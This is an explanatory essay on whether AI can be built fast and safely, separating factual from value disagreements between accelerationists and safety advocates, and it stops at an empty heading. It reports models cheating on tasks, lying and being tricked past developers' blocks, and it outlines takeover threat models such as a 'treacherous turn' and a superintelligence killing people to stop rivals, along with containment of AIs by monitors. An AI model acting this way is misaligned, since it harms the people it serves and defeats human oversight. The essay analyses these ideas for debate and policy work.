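# Can AI be developed fast and safely? Where accelerationists and safety advocates disagree on facts and on values

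## What is in dispute, and how to tell a question of fact from a question of value

Accelerationists and safety advocates disagree about how quickly companies and governments should build artificial intelligence (AI) systems more capable than today's. An accelerationist holds that faster development is better on balance and that slowing it does more harm than good. A safety advocate holds that the risks of advanced AI justify limits on how fast developers build or release it. Many people fit neither description neatly and hold a combined position, in which they want the benefits soon but would also make real sacrifices for safety.

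This division leaves out much of what worries people about AI. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) describes a third group, AI ethics, whose members work mostly on harms from existing systems, such as bias and the loss of privacy. Some of them dismiss talk of human extinction as a distraction. Häggström, a mathematician who sympathizes with the safety side, would like the ethics and safety groups to ally against the accelerationists. He concedes that the sides do not always line up that way, since at a public debate in June 2023 an accelerationist and an AI ethicist argued together against two safety advocates.

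### The basic terms

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. This is hard because developers train modern systems on examples and feedback instead of writing the goals in line by line, and they can check only imperfectly what a system has learned. Some writers use the word more broadly, to mean that a system's goals match the good of humanity. In the narrower sense, a perfectly aligned system could still do great harm if its developer wanted it to.

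Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Häggström argues that superintelligence could pose such a risk. On this account, a machine vastly better than people at the skills needed to take over the world is possible and may come fairly soon. Unless its makers take great care, it may have goals that leave out human welfare, because high intelligence does not guarantee decent aims. Almost any aim would also give it reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. Häggström grants that nobody has strictly proved the claim about goals, but thinks it would be foolish to ignore it.

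Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems, which then speed up the next round. Häggström treats skill at AI research as especially important because once machines match people at it, this process could make progress orders of magnitude faster. Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI. Officials can measure compute more easily than capability, so people who want limits on AI often propose defining them in terms of compute.

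### From a pause to pacing, 2023–2026

The argument reached a wide public in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter signed by more than 30,000 people, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the labs would not. The institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, proposed a fairly narrow pause. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) said that other AI research could continue, that products already on the market could stay there, and that a threshold of training compute could determine which projects had to stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long warned that AI could end humanity, wrote in TIME that he had not signed because the letter understated the danger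 and asked for too little.

That October the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen took the opposite side in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). He wrote that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and called the deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". His list of "patron saints" included Beff Jezos, the pseudonym of a leading advocate of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement then gaining followers online.

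Six weeks later Vitalik Buterin, cofounder of the Ethereum blockchain, replied in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He agreed that delaying technology in general by even a decade is very harmful, and admitted that any argument for slowing down made him uneasy. But he treated AI as an exception that calls for unusual care, and proposed speeding up defensive technologies. Nielsen (2023) observed in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that no single slogan, such as "stop" or "go faster", fits this position. In the same month as Buterin's reply, OpenAI's board briefly removed its chief executive, Sam Altman. A columnist in Prospect presented the affair as an apparent contest between accelerationists and "doomers", the unflattering name for people who fear that AI could destroy humanity.

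By 2026 some of the people building the most advanced systems were asking for a slower pace. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support work on tools for slowing automated AI development. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, one of those companies, followed in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, while a pause halts that growth for a fixed time or until developers meet some condition. Amodei wants pacing but still opposes a pause, and he thinks one in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment.

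### The test

An empirical disagreement is about how the world is or what would happen if people acted in a certain way. Evidence could settle it in principle, though that evidence may come late. A value disagreement is about what is worth having or risking, and it can persist between people who accept all the same evidence. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's conclusion. Many disagreements are over questions that are cruxes for neither side, and people can argue about those for years without changing their conclusions.

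One way to tell a question of fact from a question of value is to ask whether two people who agreed on every fact and forecast would still choose differently. If they would, they differ in values. If not, their dispute was over facts, even if it was argued in moral terms. Andreessen's charge of murder is an example of a factual dispute that sounds moral. A safety advocate can agree that it is terrible to let people die of curable diseases, and deny only that building AI faster would mean fewer deaths in the end.

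Much of the ground between the two camps depends on beliefs of fact. In an older essay for readers already worried about AI, Hobbhahn and Räuker set out four views, each friendlier to speed than the one before:

- Anything that brings very powerful AI sooner is bad.
- Some acceleration is tolerable as a by-product of safety research.
- Careful developers should push ahead in order to control who gets the technology.
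- Acceleration is good, because researchers have solved alignment or will solve it in time.

They then asked what a person would have to believe to hold each view. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard has reason to choose the view at the top of the list, and someone who thinks other developers are reckless has reason to want the careful ones in control. Hobbhahn and Räuker could not identify any of the first three views as clearly superior. A reader could move down most of their list by changing forecasts but not values.

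### A one-year delay, with invented numbers

Two imaginary people, Mira and Tomas, must decide whether to delay a powerful AI system by one year. Both value every living person's life equally, and value nothing else. Both expect the system, if it works as hoped, to prevent 40 million deaths a year, so a year's delay would lead to 40 million more deaths. Both think a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, and that one more year of safety research would remove a fifth of the risk. They differ only on the size of that risk, which Mira puts at 10% and Tomas at 1%.

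Mira estimates that the extra year lowers the risk from 10% to 8%. Two per cent of eight billion people is 160 million, so the delay would save that many lives on average. That is four times the 40 million lives that would be lost by waiting, so she wants to wait. Tomas estimates that the risk falls from 1% to 0.8%, so the delay would save 16 million lives on average, fewer than the 40 million lost. He wants to build now. They have the same values and would make the same choice if they agreed on the risk.

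The crux between Mira and Tomas is whether the risk is above 2.5%, the level above which waiting is better on their shared assumptions. Evidence that moved Tomas from 1% to 2% would double his estimate without changing his decision. A second crux is safety productivity, meaning how much a given amount of safety research lowers the risk. If Mira came to believe that the extra year would remove less than a twentieth of the risk, she would side with Tomas, even though she would still think the danger ten times as great as he does.

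Another person, Leila, accepts all of Tomas's estimates, including the 1%. They also agree that if humanity survives, about a trillion people will live in later centuries, and that a year's delay would hardly change that number. Tomas gives those possible people no weight, while Leila counts them like anyone else. For her, the delay saves 0.2% of roughly a trillion lives, or about two billion, so she wants to wait. No experiment on an AI system would settle their disagreement, because they already agree about what it would find. They disagree about population ethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with how to value lives that may never exist.

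| | Whose lives count | Risk if built now | Risk after a year | Average lives saved by waiting | Lives lost by waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | People alive | 10% | 8% | 160 million | 40 million | Wait |
| Tomas | People alive | 1% | 0.8% | 16 million | 40 million | Build now |
| Leila | People alive and future people | 1% | 0.8% | About 2 billion | 40 million | Wait |

Whether the difference in values between Tomas and Leila has any practical effect depends on the facts. At Mira's figure of 10%, all three would wait, so nobody would need to settle what future people are worth. At a risk of one in 4,000, Leila would still want the delay and Tomas would think it absurd. Their values lead them to different choices only when the risk is between levels that low and 2.5%.

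The example may oversimplify by giving each person a single figure for the risk, as if only the delay could change it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" and argues that the risk depends heavily on what developers and governments choose to do. If he is right, two people who quote different percentages may simply be assuming different behaviour by the companies involved, and it would be worth asking them about that first.

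### Where the test works badly

Some disagreements are hard to classify as questions of fact or of value because they concern what to do before the facts are known. One is about who bears the burden of proof. The Future of Life Institute and its co-signatories wanted developers to follow safety protocols that would make their systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", which means developers must show that a system is safe. Andreessen attacks the Precautionary Principle, roughly the rule that a new technology must wait until someone has shown it to be safe. He calls the principle "deeply immoral" and thinks it would have prevented nearly all progress since the discovery of fire.

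The phrase about reasonable doubt comes from criminal law, where two jurors may agree that a defendant is 90% likely to be guilty and still vote differently because one of them minds a wrongful conviction more. They differ in values, but the choice of a standard also depends on facts, especially whether people could correct a mistake afterwards, and on which past cases resemble the present one. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin accepts that those who opposed the telephone or the printing press turned out to be wrong. But he doubts that their record is much of a guide to AI, which he thinks is more like humans surpassing monkeys. Nobody can measure which comparison is right, but the answer is hardly a matter of taste.

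Deep uncertainty causes a different problem. Mira and Tomas agreed on every forecast, which meant agreeing on numbers, but real forecasters have much less to go on. Buterin cites a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers put the chance that AI kills everyone at 5–10% on average, along with public estimates from other people above 25%. None of these figures is based on a record of past cases, and the one event that would plainly confirm the highest of them would leave nobody alive to learn from it. People therefore have to decide how to treat arguments they can neither verify nor refute. Buterin is wary of speculative stories with many steps, but thinks this one merits at least a little worry because it has survived over a decade of scrutiny. Häggström is more insistent, and calls it reckless to treat uncertainty as grounds for assuming that superhuman AI is decades away. The columnist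 in Prospect concludes nearly the opposite, arguing that people are poor at solving problems far from their own experience and would do better to attend to harms from systems already in use. All three could look at the same evidence and still treat such arguments differently. It seems wrong to call these habits of mind "values", since a person can defend or criticise them by how well they have worked before, but they are not plain facts either.

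People may also hold beliefs that serve their own interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage. Investors in AI, on the other hand, have a financial reason to believe the risks are remote. Groups can also influence what their members believe. Häggström suspects that some AI ethicists came to believe extinction scenarios were silly partly by mocking them so often, though he labels this the most speculative part of his essay. Even when everyone is honest, the two sides are likely to differ because people who race to build a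 technology tend to fear it less than those who campaign against it.

The test works poorly here because it asks people to imagine agreeing on the facts, and a person with a stake in one answer may never agree, whatever the evidence. To an observer, this disagreement looks just like a difference of values. Still, a person's interest in a belief is a poor reason to call it false. Whether an extra year would make AI safer does not depend on whether Anthropic would profit from it, and researchers can study that question without first deciding whom to trust. Karpf, however, asks who should have the power to set the pace, and the candidates' interests are a large part of the evidence on that question.

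## The case for building AI as fast as possible

Accelerationists give several reasons for speed, and a person can accept some and reject others. Beff Jezos announced e/acc on Twitter in May 2022, according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis. In a public audio discussion, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), he said that he and his friends had wanted to "troll" effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do the most good they can, many of whom worry about AI. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), by Jezos and bayeslord, bases its case for speed on physics and evolution. Andreessen's manifesto relies more on economics and history. Matthew Barnett, an effective altruist who disagrees with most of the movement about AI, relied on what he had seen AI models do.

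### The benefits that delay would cost

Andreessen thinks growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Since rich countries are losing population and resources are limited, he concludes that lasting growth depends on technology. He considers AI especially important because he sees it as a "universal problem solver" that can prevent deaths from causes as different as pandemics and car crashes. To those who suspect that investors like himself would take most of the gains, he replies that the economist William Nordhaus found that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of the value it produces. On that estimate, a slowdown would cost the public far more than it would cost the companies.

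Almost everyone on both sides would agree with the value behind this argument, that it is good to save lives and make people richer. They disagree about how many lives AI is likely to save and how many deaths it is likely to cause. A commenter in *What is up with e/acc* explains that many in the movement see opponents of AI much like people who want to ban penicillin. They think a rogue AI is so unlikely that the expected deaths from one are few compared with the lives AI would save. Tomas reasoned the same way in the example of the one-year delay.

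Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, asked who wanted to slow medical AI, and what Andreessen had to say about the lives that AI could end. Accelerationists can fairly reply to the first question that slowing general-purpose AI would also delay cures, if those models are to do the work of human researchers and speed up medical progress, as Barnett expects. Andreessen has much less to say about the lives AI could end. He only lists "existential risk" among the names of a six-decade "demoralization campaign". He can't rely on Nordhaus's figure here either, because it describes how people share the gains from inventions and leaves out harm to bystanders.

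Barnett cares a good deal about people alive now, but he would probably refuse a cure for ageing if it raised the chance of human extinction by 40 percentage points. He favours speed because he thinks it would raise that chance by much less, and his reasons for thinking so are mostly about alignment.

### Barnett's evidence on alignment

Engineers make most technologies safe by building them, finding out what goes wrong and fixing it. Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks the same approach works for AI. According to the Korean report *"Pacing AI" vs "Solve It with Technology"* (Jeong, 2026), he said at Dreamforce, a software industry conference, in September 2026 that safety is a top priority but an engineering problem, and that nobody has to give up speed to get it. He said companies can manage the risks with enough testing, and should not release a product whose safety they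 cannot confirm. That rule would not cover anything that goes wrong before release, while a company is training a model or using it internally.

Barnett offers evidence that the engineering will be fairly easy. He spent dozens of hours testing GPT-4 and judged it more law-abiding, thoughtful and ethical than a large fraction of humans. It reasoned well even about odd thought experiments almost certainly absent from its training data, so he doubted it was repeating memorized answers. He granted that GPT-4 might be lying about its motives, or might understand human morality without caring about it. But he found it more plausible that good behaviour carries over to new situations, like many other things models learn.

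Barnett then extended the argument to systems smarter than people. Judging work is usually easier than producing it, so people should be able to tell when an AI slightly smarter than themselves is behaving badly, and correct it during training. Once they have aligned that system, it can help them judge a slightly smarter one, and so on. He saw no realistic level of intelligence at which this process would have to fail.

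The test results are facts of a sort, but they are old, and the rest of the argument is forecast. GPT-4 came out more than three and a half years ago. If Amodei is right that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, GPT-4's good behavior is weak evidence about its successors. A model also has little to gain from answering moral questions badly in conversation, so a situation where it could gain by cheating would be a harder test.

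A reader questioned whether Barnett's chain, in which each model supervises a slightly stronger one, would work. If it did, the reader argued, people could have used a chain starting with GPT-2, a far weaker model, to supervise GPT-4. The reader cited experiments in which weak models trained stronger ones. Chains helped with chess puzzles but not with reward modelling, the step in which developers teach a system like ChatGPT which answers people prefer. The reader thought a chain might work if every model in it could reason carefully about what people would want if they knew more, but thought GPT-4 could not do this well enough. An accelerationist could answer that later models come closer. Researchers can test this, so evidence could settle this part of the dispute.

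### Unaligned AIs inside existing institutions

Barnett also argues that failed alignment need not be a disaster. Many safety advocates fear a "treacherous turn", in which an AI with bad goals behaves well while it is weak and seizes control once it is strong. Barnett doubts that any single AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expects unaligned AIs to campaign for legal rights instead, and then to trade their work for property. Trade can make both sides richer, so people might gain from dealing with such AIs without sharing their aims. He compares them to genetically engineered humans, who he expects would mostly work within existing institutions even if they came to outthink everyone else. He is also more willing than most people to grant such AIs moral standing.

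The comparison with engineered humans seems to me to be doing too much work here, or at least more than it can bear.

 

Engineered humans would grow up among other people and need much of what other people need, whereas anyone with enough compute can run thousands of copies of an AI model. The argument from trade also assumes that AIs would keep respecting human property once they could safely take it. Barnett answers that no single AI would be powerful enough to take it. He doesn't settle whether many AIs would act together, which nobody can yet check. One sympathetic reader agreed that a global takeover was unlikely, but still thought it deserved serious precautions.

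### Distrust of central control

Andreessen objects both to slowing AI and to the people who would slow it. He borrows from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no central planner can gather the knowledge needed to run an economy because it is scattered among buyers and sellers. Jezos and bayeslord make a similar point about regulators. They write that anyone who tries to steer society from the top has a simplified picture of a chaotic system, and that information decays as it moves up the hierarchy. They add that corruption at the top can ruin the whole arrangement. In the 2023 audio discussion, one of the founders complained of people who would destroy the economic system and "give the keys to a few hall monitors".

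Jezos and bayeslord also draw on evolution to argue that regulation slows progress by making companies more alike. According to Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, a population's average fitness rises faster when its members vary more in fitness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of an industry triples in size each year while the other half stays the same, so the average growth factor is 2. After a year, the fast growers make up three quarters of the industry, and the average has risen to 2.5. If the two halves had grown by factors of 1.5 and 2.5, the average would also have started at 2, but with a quarter of the variance it would have risen only to 2.125.

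Trying many variants works only if the population survives the ones that fail. If one bad variant can destroy all the others, each new variant also adds to the risk, and safety advocates fear that AI is such a case. Accelerationists reply that a single approved path is fragile too, because a mistake by the people in charge affects everyone. Both points can be true, and which matters more depends on how large the first serious failure would be.

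A commenter in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* thinks the main difference between the camps is whether they believe markets alone align AI. Sellers lose business when their products disappoint buyers, but a dangerous AI might harm people who never bought anything from its maker. How well markets handle such cases is a question of fact. Andreessen also believes "in risk, in leaps into the unknown", a value that evidence about markets wouldn't change. Someone who admires boldness for its own sake may accept a gamble that a more cautious person with the same forecasts would refuse.

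### The argument from thermodynamics

Jezos and bayeslord also hold that the universe favours acceleration. They start from the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter can rearrange itself to draw more energy from its surroundings, and infer that futures in which matter captures more usable energy are far more probable. Life captures energy by reproducing, and intelligence helps it find more. They regard capitalism as another form of intelligence, which moves resources to the organizations that use them best. The aim of e/acc is to follow this "will of the universe", with no special loyalty to biological life.

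Even if the physics is right, it describes only what tends to happen, not whether it is good. One reader of the notes imagined a doctor who leaves a woman's cancer untreated because her body will return nutrients to the ecosystem. According to a contributor to *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, supporters answer this objection by saying that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. That is a prediction, not a defense of the outcome. And if regulation can slow progress, as Jezos and bayeslord complain, then people do have some influence over the pace. Accelerationists could drop the thermodynamic argument, since none of their other arguments depend on it.

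### Past scares about technology

Andreessen's main historical example of excessive caution is nuclear power. In 1973 President Richard Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, but the United States did not build them. Andreessen blames the Precautionary Principle and calls the failure to deploy nuclear power "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". Barnett finds it difficult to name any technology that society clearly regulates too lightly, so he expects governments to overreact to AI even without encouragement from safety advocates.

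The historical record is a matter of fact, but the conclusion people draw from it depends on which cases they count. A reader suggested synthetic biology and gain-of-function research to Barnett as counterexamples. In gain-of-function research, scientists alter pathogens in ways that can make them more dangerous. Asbestos and leaded petrol are also counterexamples, since governments restricted both long after doctors had evidence of harm.

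Another reader argued that AI will probably change the world irreversibly, and that people should use the time before then to learn. This reader thought that raising the chance of an excellent future by two per cent was far more important than reaching it ten years sooner. Barnett replied that the same reasoning would have favoured delaying the industrial revolution and much moral progress. The reader partly accepted the comparison but said that caution might have been the right attitude at the time, even though things turned out well. Their disagreement is partly about values, because a ten-year delay matters much more to someone who cares mainly about people now alive.

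### Replies to the slowdown calls of September 2026

Amodei called for pacing on 12 September 2026, after two Anthropic researchers warned that week that AI could cause human extinction. The next day, reporters asked President Donald Trump whether the industry should slow down or face more regulation. In Reuters' *Trump says ‘very negative forces’ raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026), he blamed "very negative forces" for raising "things that won't happen" and said he wanted to keep the US lead over China. He offered no evidence that these things won't happen, and he had a political interest in the industry's success because AI leaders had supported his initiatives and his administration had largely embraced their companies.

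David Sacks, a technology entrepreneur who chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, defended an approach he had helped to run as the White House's AI and crypto "czar" until March. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, but to stop asking for an official approval process or a waiver from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. He accused them of wanting the waiver "so you can form a cartel". He also argued that they already had commercial reasons to be careful, because customers avoid models that behave in "unpredictable or unauthorized ways" and a company could face huge claims if its product enabled a damaging cyberattack.

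Sacks did not deny the danger, but claimed that market pressure and liability are enough to control it. That is a factual claim, and it is doubtful for the largest harms, because no company could pay for a catastrophe and there might be nobody left to sue it. A company that slows down alone may also lose business to its rivals. Sacks answered that the leading companies could simply agree not to build superintelligence. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that within about a week, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI, using the companies' own public statements as evidence. The lawsuit does not prove that such an agreement is illegal, but it gives the companies a reason to want legal protection. Some people who favour safety talks still distrust the request for it. *How to Govern the Pacing of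 the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it "a ruse" and proposes another way to organize the talks.

The conservative Washington Free Beacon's editorial *Hey Dario* (2026) sided with Sacks, praised Trump's "common sense" and advised technology leaders to "shut up and code". It also attacked Amodei's sincerity and warned that global pacing would give up the American lead. Doubts about Amodei's motives do not reduce the risk. Later that month TIME published Ravi Kumar S's opinion essay *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (2026).

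Huang had the clearest financial stake. Nvidia, valued at more than $5 trillion (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Jensen Huang’s Pragmatic AI Outlook vs Peers*), sells chips to the companies that Amodei wanted to slow. At Dreamforce, Huang urged the industry to run as fast as it could and said "We don't need any new laws" (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). He then told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero. Only weeks earlier, he had said labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). The two statements are consistent if Huang believes that no lab is in that position. But his advice left that judgment to the labs, and the heads of several had just expressed sympathy with Amodei's concerns.

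## The case for stopping, or for slowing over many years

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth, though they decline to name a year. Huang, by contrast, put the risk that AI would end the world by 2030 at zero. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out in September 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they regard loss of control as the default outcome of building superhuman AI.

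### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to be lethal

Their argument starts from how developers train AI. A training program adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, until the system's outputs score well. Nobody can read the system's aims off the weights or write new aims into them. Many different aims could produce the same good scores in training but lead to different behavior later. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar provided energy. People later invented sweeteners with the taste and almost none of the energy. A superintelligence might end up just as far from what its makers wanted once it had options it never had in training.

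*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways a superintelligence could cause human extinction without hating anyone. It might kill people to stop them from building a rival, or they might die as a side effect of its other plans. *Contra Collier on IABIED* points out that the argument applies even to a careful Western company, because nobody yet has a method that would make such a system safe.

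Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, cite the failures of current systems as evidence. Users can still trick models into giving answers that developers tried to block, and models sometimes cheat on tasks or lie despite developers' best efforts. These failures show that training is unreliable, but they are weaker evidence about what goals a far more capable system would have. Barnett drew the opposite lesson from GPT-4. A review in Lawfare says the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The certainty in the book's title depends on pessimistic answers to all three.

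A person can be much less certain and still want a halt. Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, since governments take strict precautions against nuclear accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. But as with Mira and Tomas, the choice also depends on how much the delay would lower the risk.

### Why trial and error might fail

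Huang's method of testing a product and fixing what goes wrong works only if people survive the failures. The book's online supplement, reproduced in a discussion of *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, divides AI development into the time "Before" any system could kill everyone and the time "After". Developers have to align AI in the first period, and the alignment has to hold in the second, under conditions that nobody could safely test beforehand.

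Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, gives the example of the Viking 1 lander, which engineers built so that they could update its software by radio after it reached Mars. In 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery, but it overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and nobody ever regained contact. The engineers had planned for mistakes, but this one destroyed their means of correcting it. Yudkowsky also discusses the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built before the Second World War. The French had learned a good deal from the previous war, but they misjudged how fast an army could cross the Ardennes forest, and after the defeat of 1940 they could not go back and extend the line.

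Several alignment researchers had already objected to earlier versions of this argument. Paul Christiano expects people to learn a lot from experiments on weaker systems, and Sam Marks thinks AIs may try to deceive people before they are good at it. Yudkowsky's defenders reply, in the comments on his essay, that he never denied this but doubts that developers will learn enough. But historical analogies can't measure how much of what developers learn from weaker systems would carry over to stronger ones. One commenter noted that Germany also had only one try in 1940, but its plan worked.

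*A non-review* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares's book for dwelling on accidents and leaving out the reactors that ran safely and the spacecraft that returned. It also argues that nothing in experience with AI so far suggests a single fatal threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares would not expect to see such a threshold in advance. They compare AI progress to climbing a ladder in the dark, where each rung brings a reward but the top one explodes and kills everyone. Their claim is hard to test because years of uneventful progress would fit both views.

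### The MIRI treaty, or Plan S

Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty, now often called Plan S, to keep anyone from building superintelligence. The United States and China would lead it and press other countries to join. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the halt might last a couple of years.

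The treaty would restrict the training of new models but leave people free to use existing ones. It would ban training that takes more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Developers would need approval and monitoring for training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but could train smaller models without permission. The upper limit is low enough to rule out a model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about four times as much. Developers could still build specialized systems, such as self-driving cars.

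A limit on computing would not work for long by itself, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed falls to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could then train it without telling anyone. So the treaty would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or helps people evade the monitoring. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to stop progress.

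Verification would rely mainly on chips, which are expensive and come from a few factories. Governments would trace existing chips through supply chains, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility, where inspectors could check that nobody was training a forbidden model. Research is harder to monitor, but Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it, few enough for governments to interview them. If a country cheated, the others would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt its project by other means.

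The treaty has no fixed end date. Its authors suggest lifting the limits once researchers have reliably solved alignment problems for years, experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence, and governments have strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. That could take decades. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but would prefer a long treaty that leaders can end early to a short one that expires too soon.

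Andreessen's objection to central control applies fully to a treaty like this. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse it, but think the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. Someone who expects many competing AIs, as Barnett does, could reasonably fear the treaty more. Scher and colleagues also concede that the treaty lacks political support, and they designed it for the AI of 2025. Once a model can do much of the work of AI research, officials would have to police how people use models as well as what they train.

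### Pause first, then negotiate

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, also wants a deal with China but would not keep AI at its present level for decades. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, sets out the group's strategy, which is for the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks fail and China's leaders seem determined to race, the group would fall back on what it calls Plan B, in which American companies resume as slowly as they can without losing to China while the government looks for ways to slow China down.

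Lifland was answering Amodei, who thinks the right choices can make the risk very small but rejects a pause. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China, so the United States probably could not do it alone. He does not think researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence, even if AI does much of the work. Scher and colleagues argue that an AI too weak to be dangerous may also be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and that people may not be able to trust a stronger one's answers.

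The group described the deal it would most like in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026. In this scenario, called Plan A, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Companies share their research with the world, or, as Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026), "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders can check it. The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text, explains the steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*:

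1. Both governments trace nearly all AI chips, an estimated 98.5% of them, and move them to data centres that each side can inspect.
2. From the early 2030s they raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities, as fast as they think is safe.
3. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as able as the best human experts. Guards, human monitors and other AIs keep these systems contained, in case their aims are bad.
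4. The contained systems work on alignment, and developers build superintelligence only when they are very sure of the results.

Alexander thinks going much slower would be dangerous too. Agreements between rivals break down, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years. A government that had hidden the missing 1.5% of chips might build a decisive weapon with them after a decade or so. Training also gets cheaper over time. And a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could happen before AI could help prevent it.

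If a deal collapsed after a few years, Plan A would at least have produced some alignment research by very able AIs, whereas Plan S would have gained little except time. Supporters of Plan S answer that officials can enforce a simple rule against training, whereas under Plan A they would have to judge repeatedly whether the next step was safe, and one mistake could leave no chance to correct it. Anyone choosing between the plans has to estimate how long the treaty would hold and whether people can safely contain AIs as clever as themselves. Both are questions of fact, but nobody can answer either with much confidence yet.

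### Superintelligence later, or never

"We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. In his group's scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Alexander tells Andreessen that if he wants a cure for cancer by 2050, Plan A will deliver one by 2035. These promises depend on a scenario in which America makes only good choices. Still, someone who wants abundance in 2035 and superintelligence in 2040 has nearly the same goal as most accelerationists and disagrees with them about order and timing.

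How much harm a delay would do depends on which benefits of AI require superintelligence. If AIs as able as top human experts could cure most diseases, few of the deaths that Andreessen worries about would occur under Plan A. More would occur under Plan S, which would hold back those AIs as well.

MIRI's treaty would also allow superintelligence eventually. So would the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, whose signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. *Pause Advocacy* reports that the statement calls for a ban until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and the public strongly supports building it.

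Fewer people reject superintelligence outright. Stop AI, a protest group, campaigns for a permanent ban. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, comes close in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), where he urges people to "close the gates" to superintelligence and build other kinds of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, writes that apart from not building superintelligence, every plan he knows of either hands control to AIs or is at least as doomed. He would welcome a better plan, so he doesn't object on principle. Someone who values human control for its own sake might still refuse a superintelligence that everyone agreed was safe, which would be a disagreement about values.

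### Three objections to a halt

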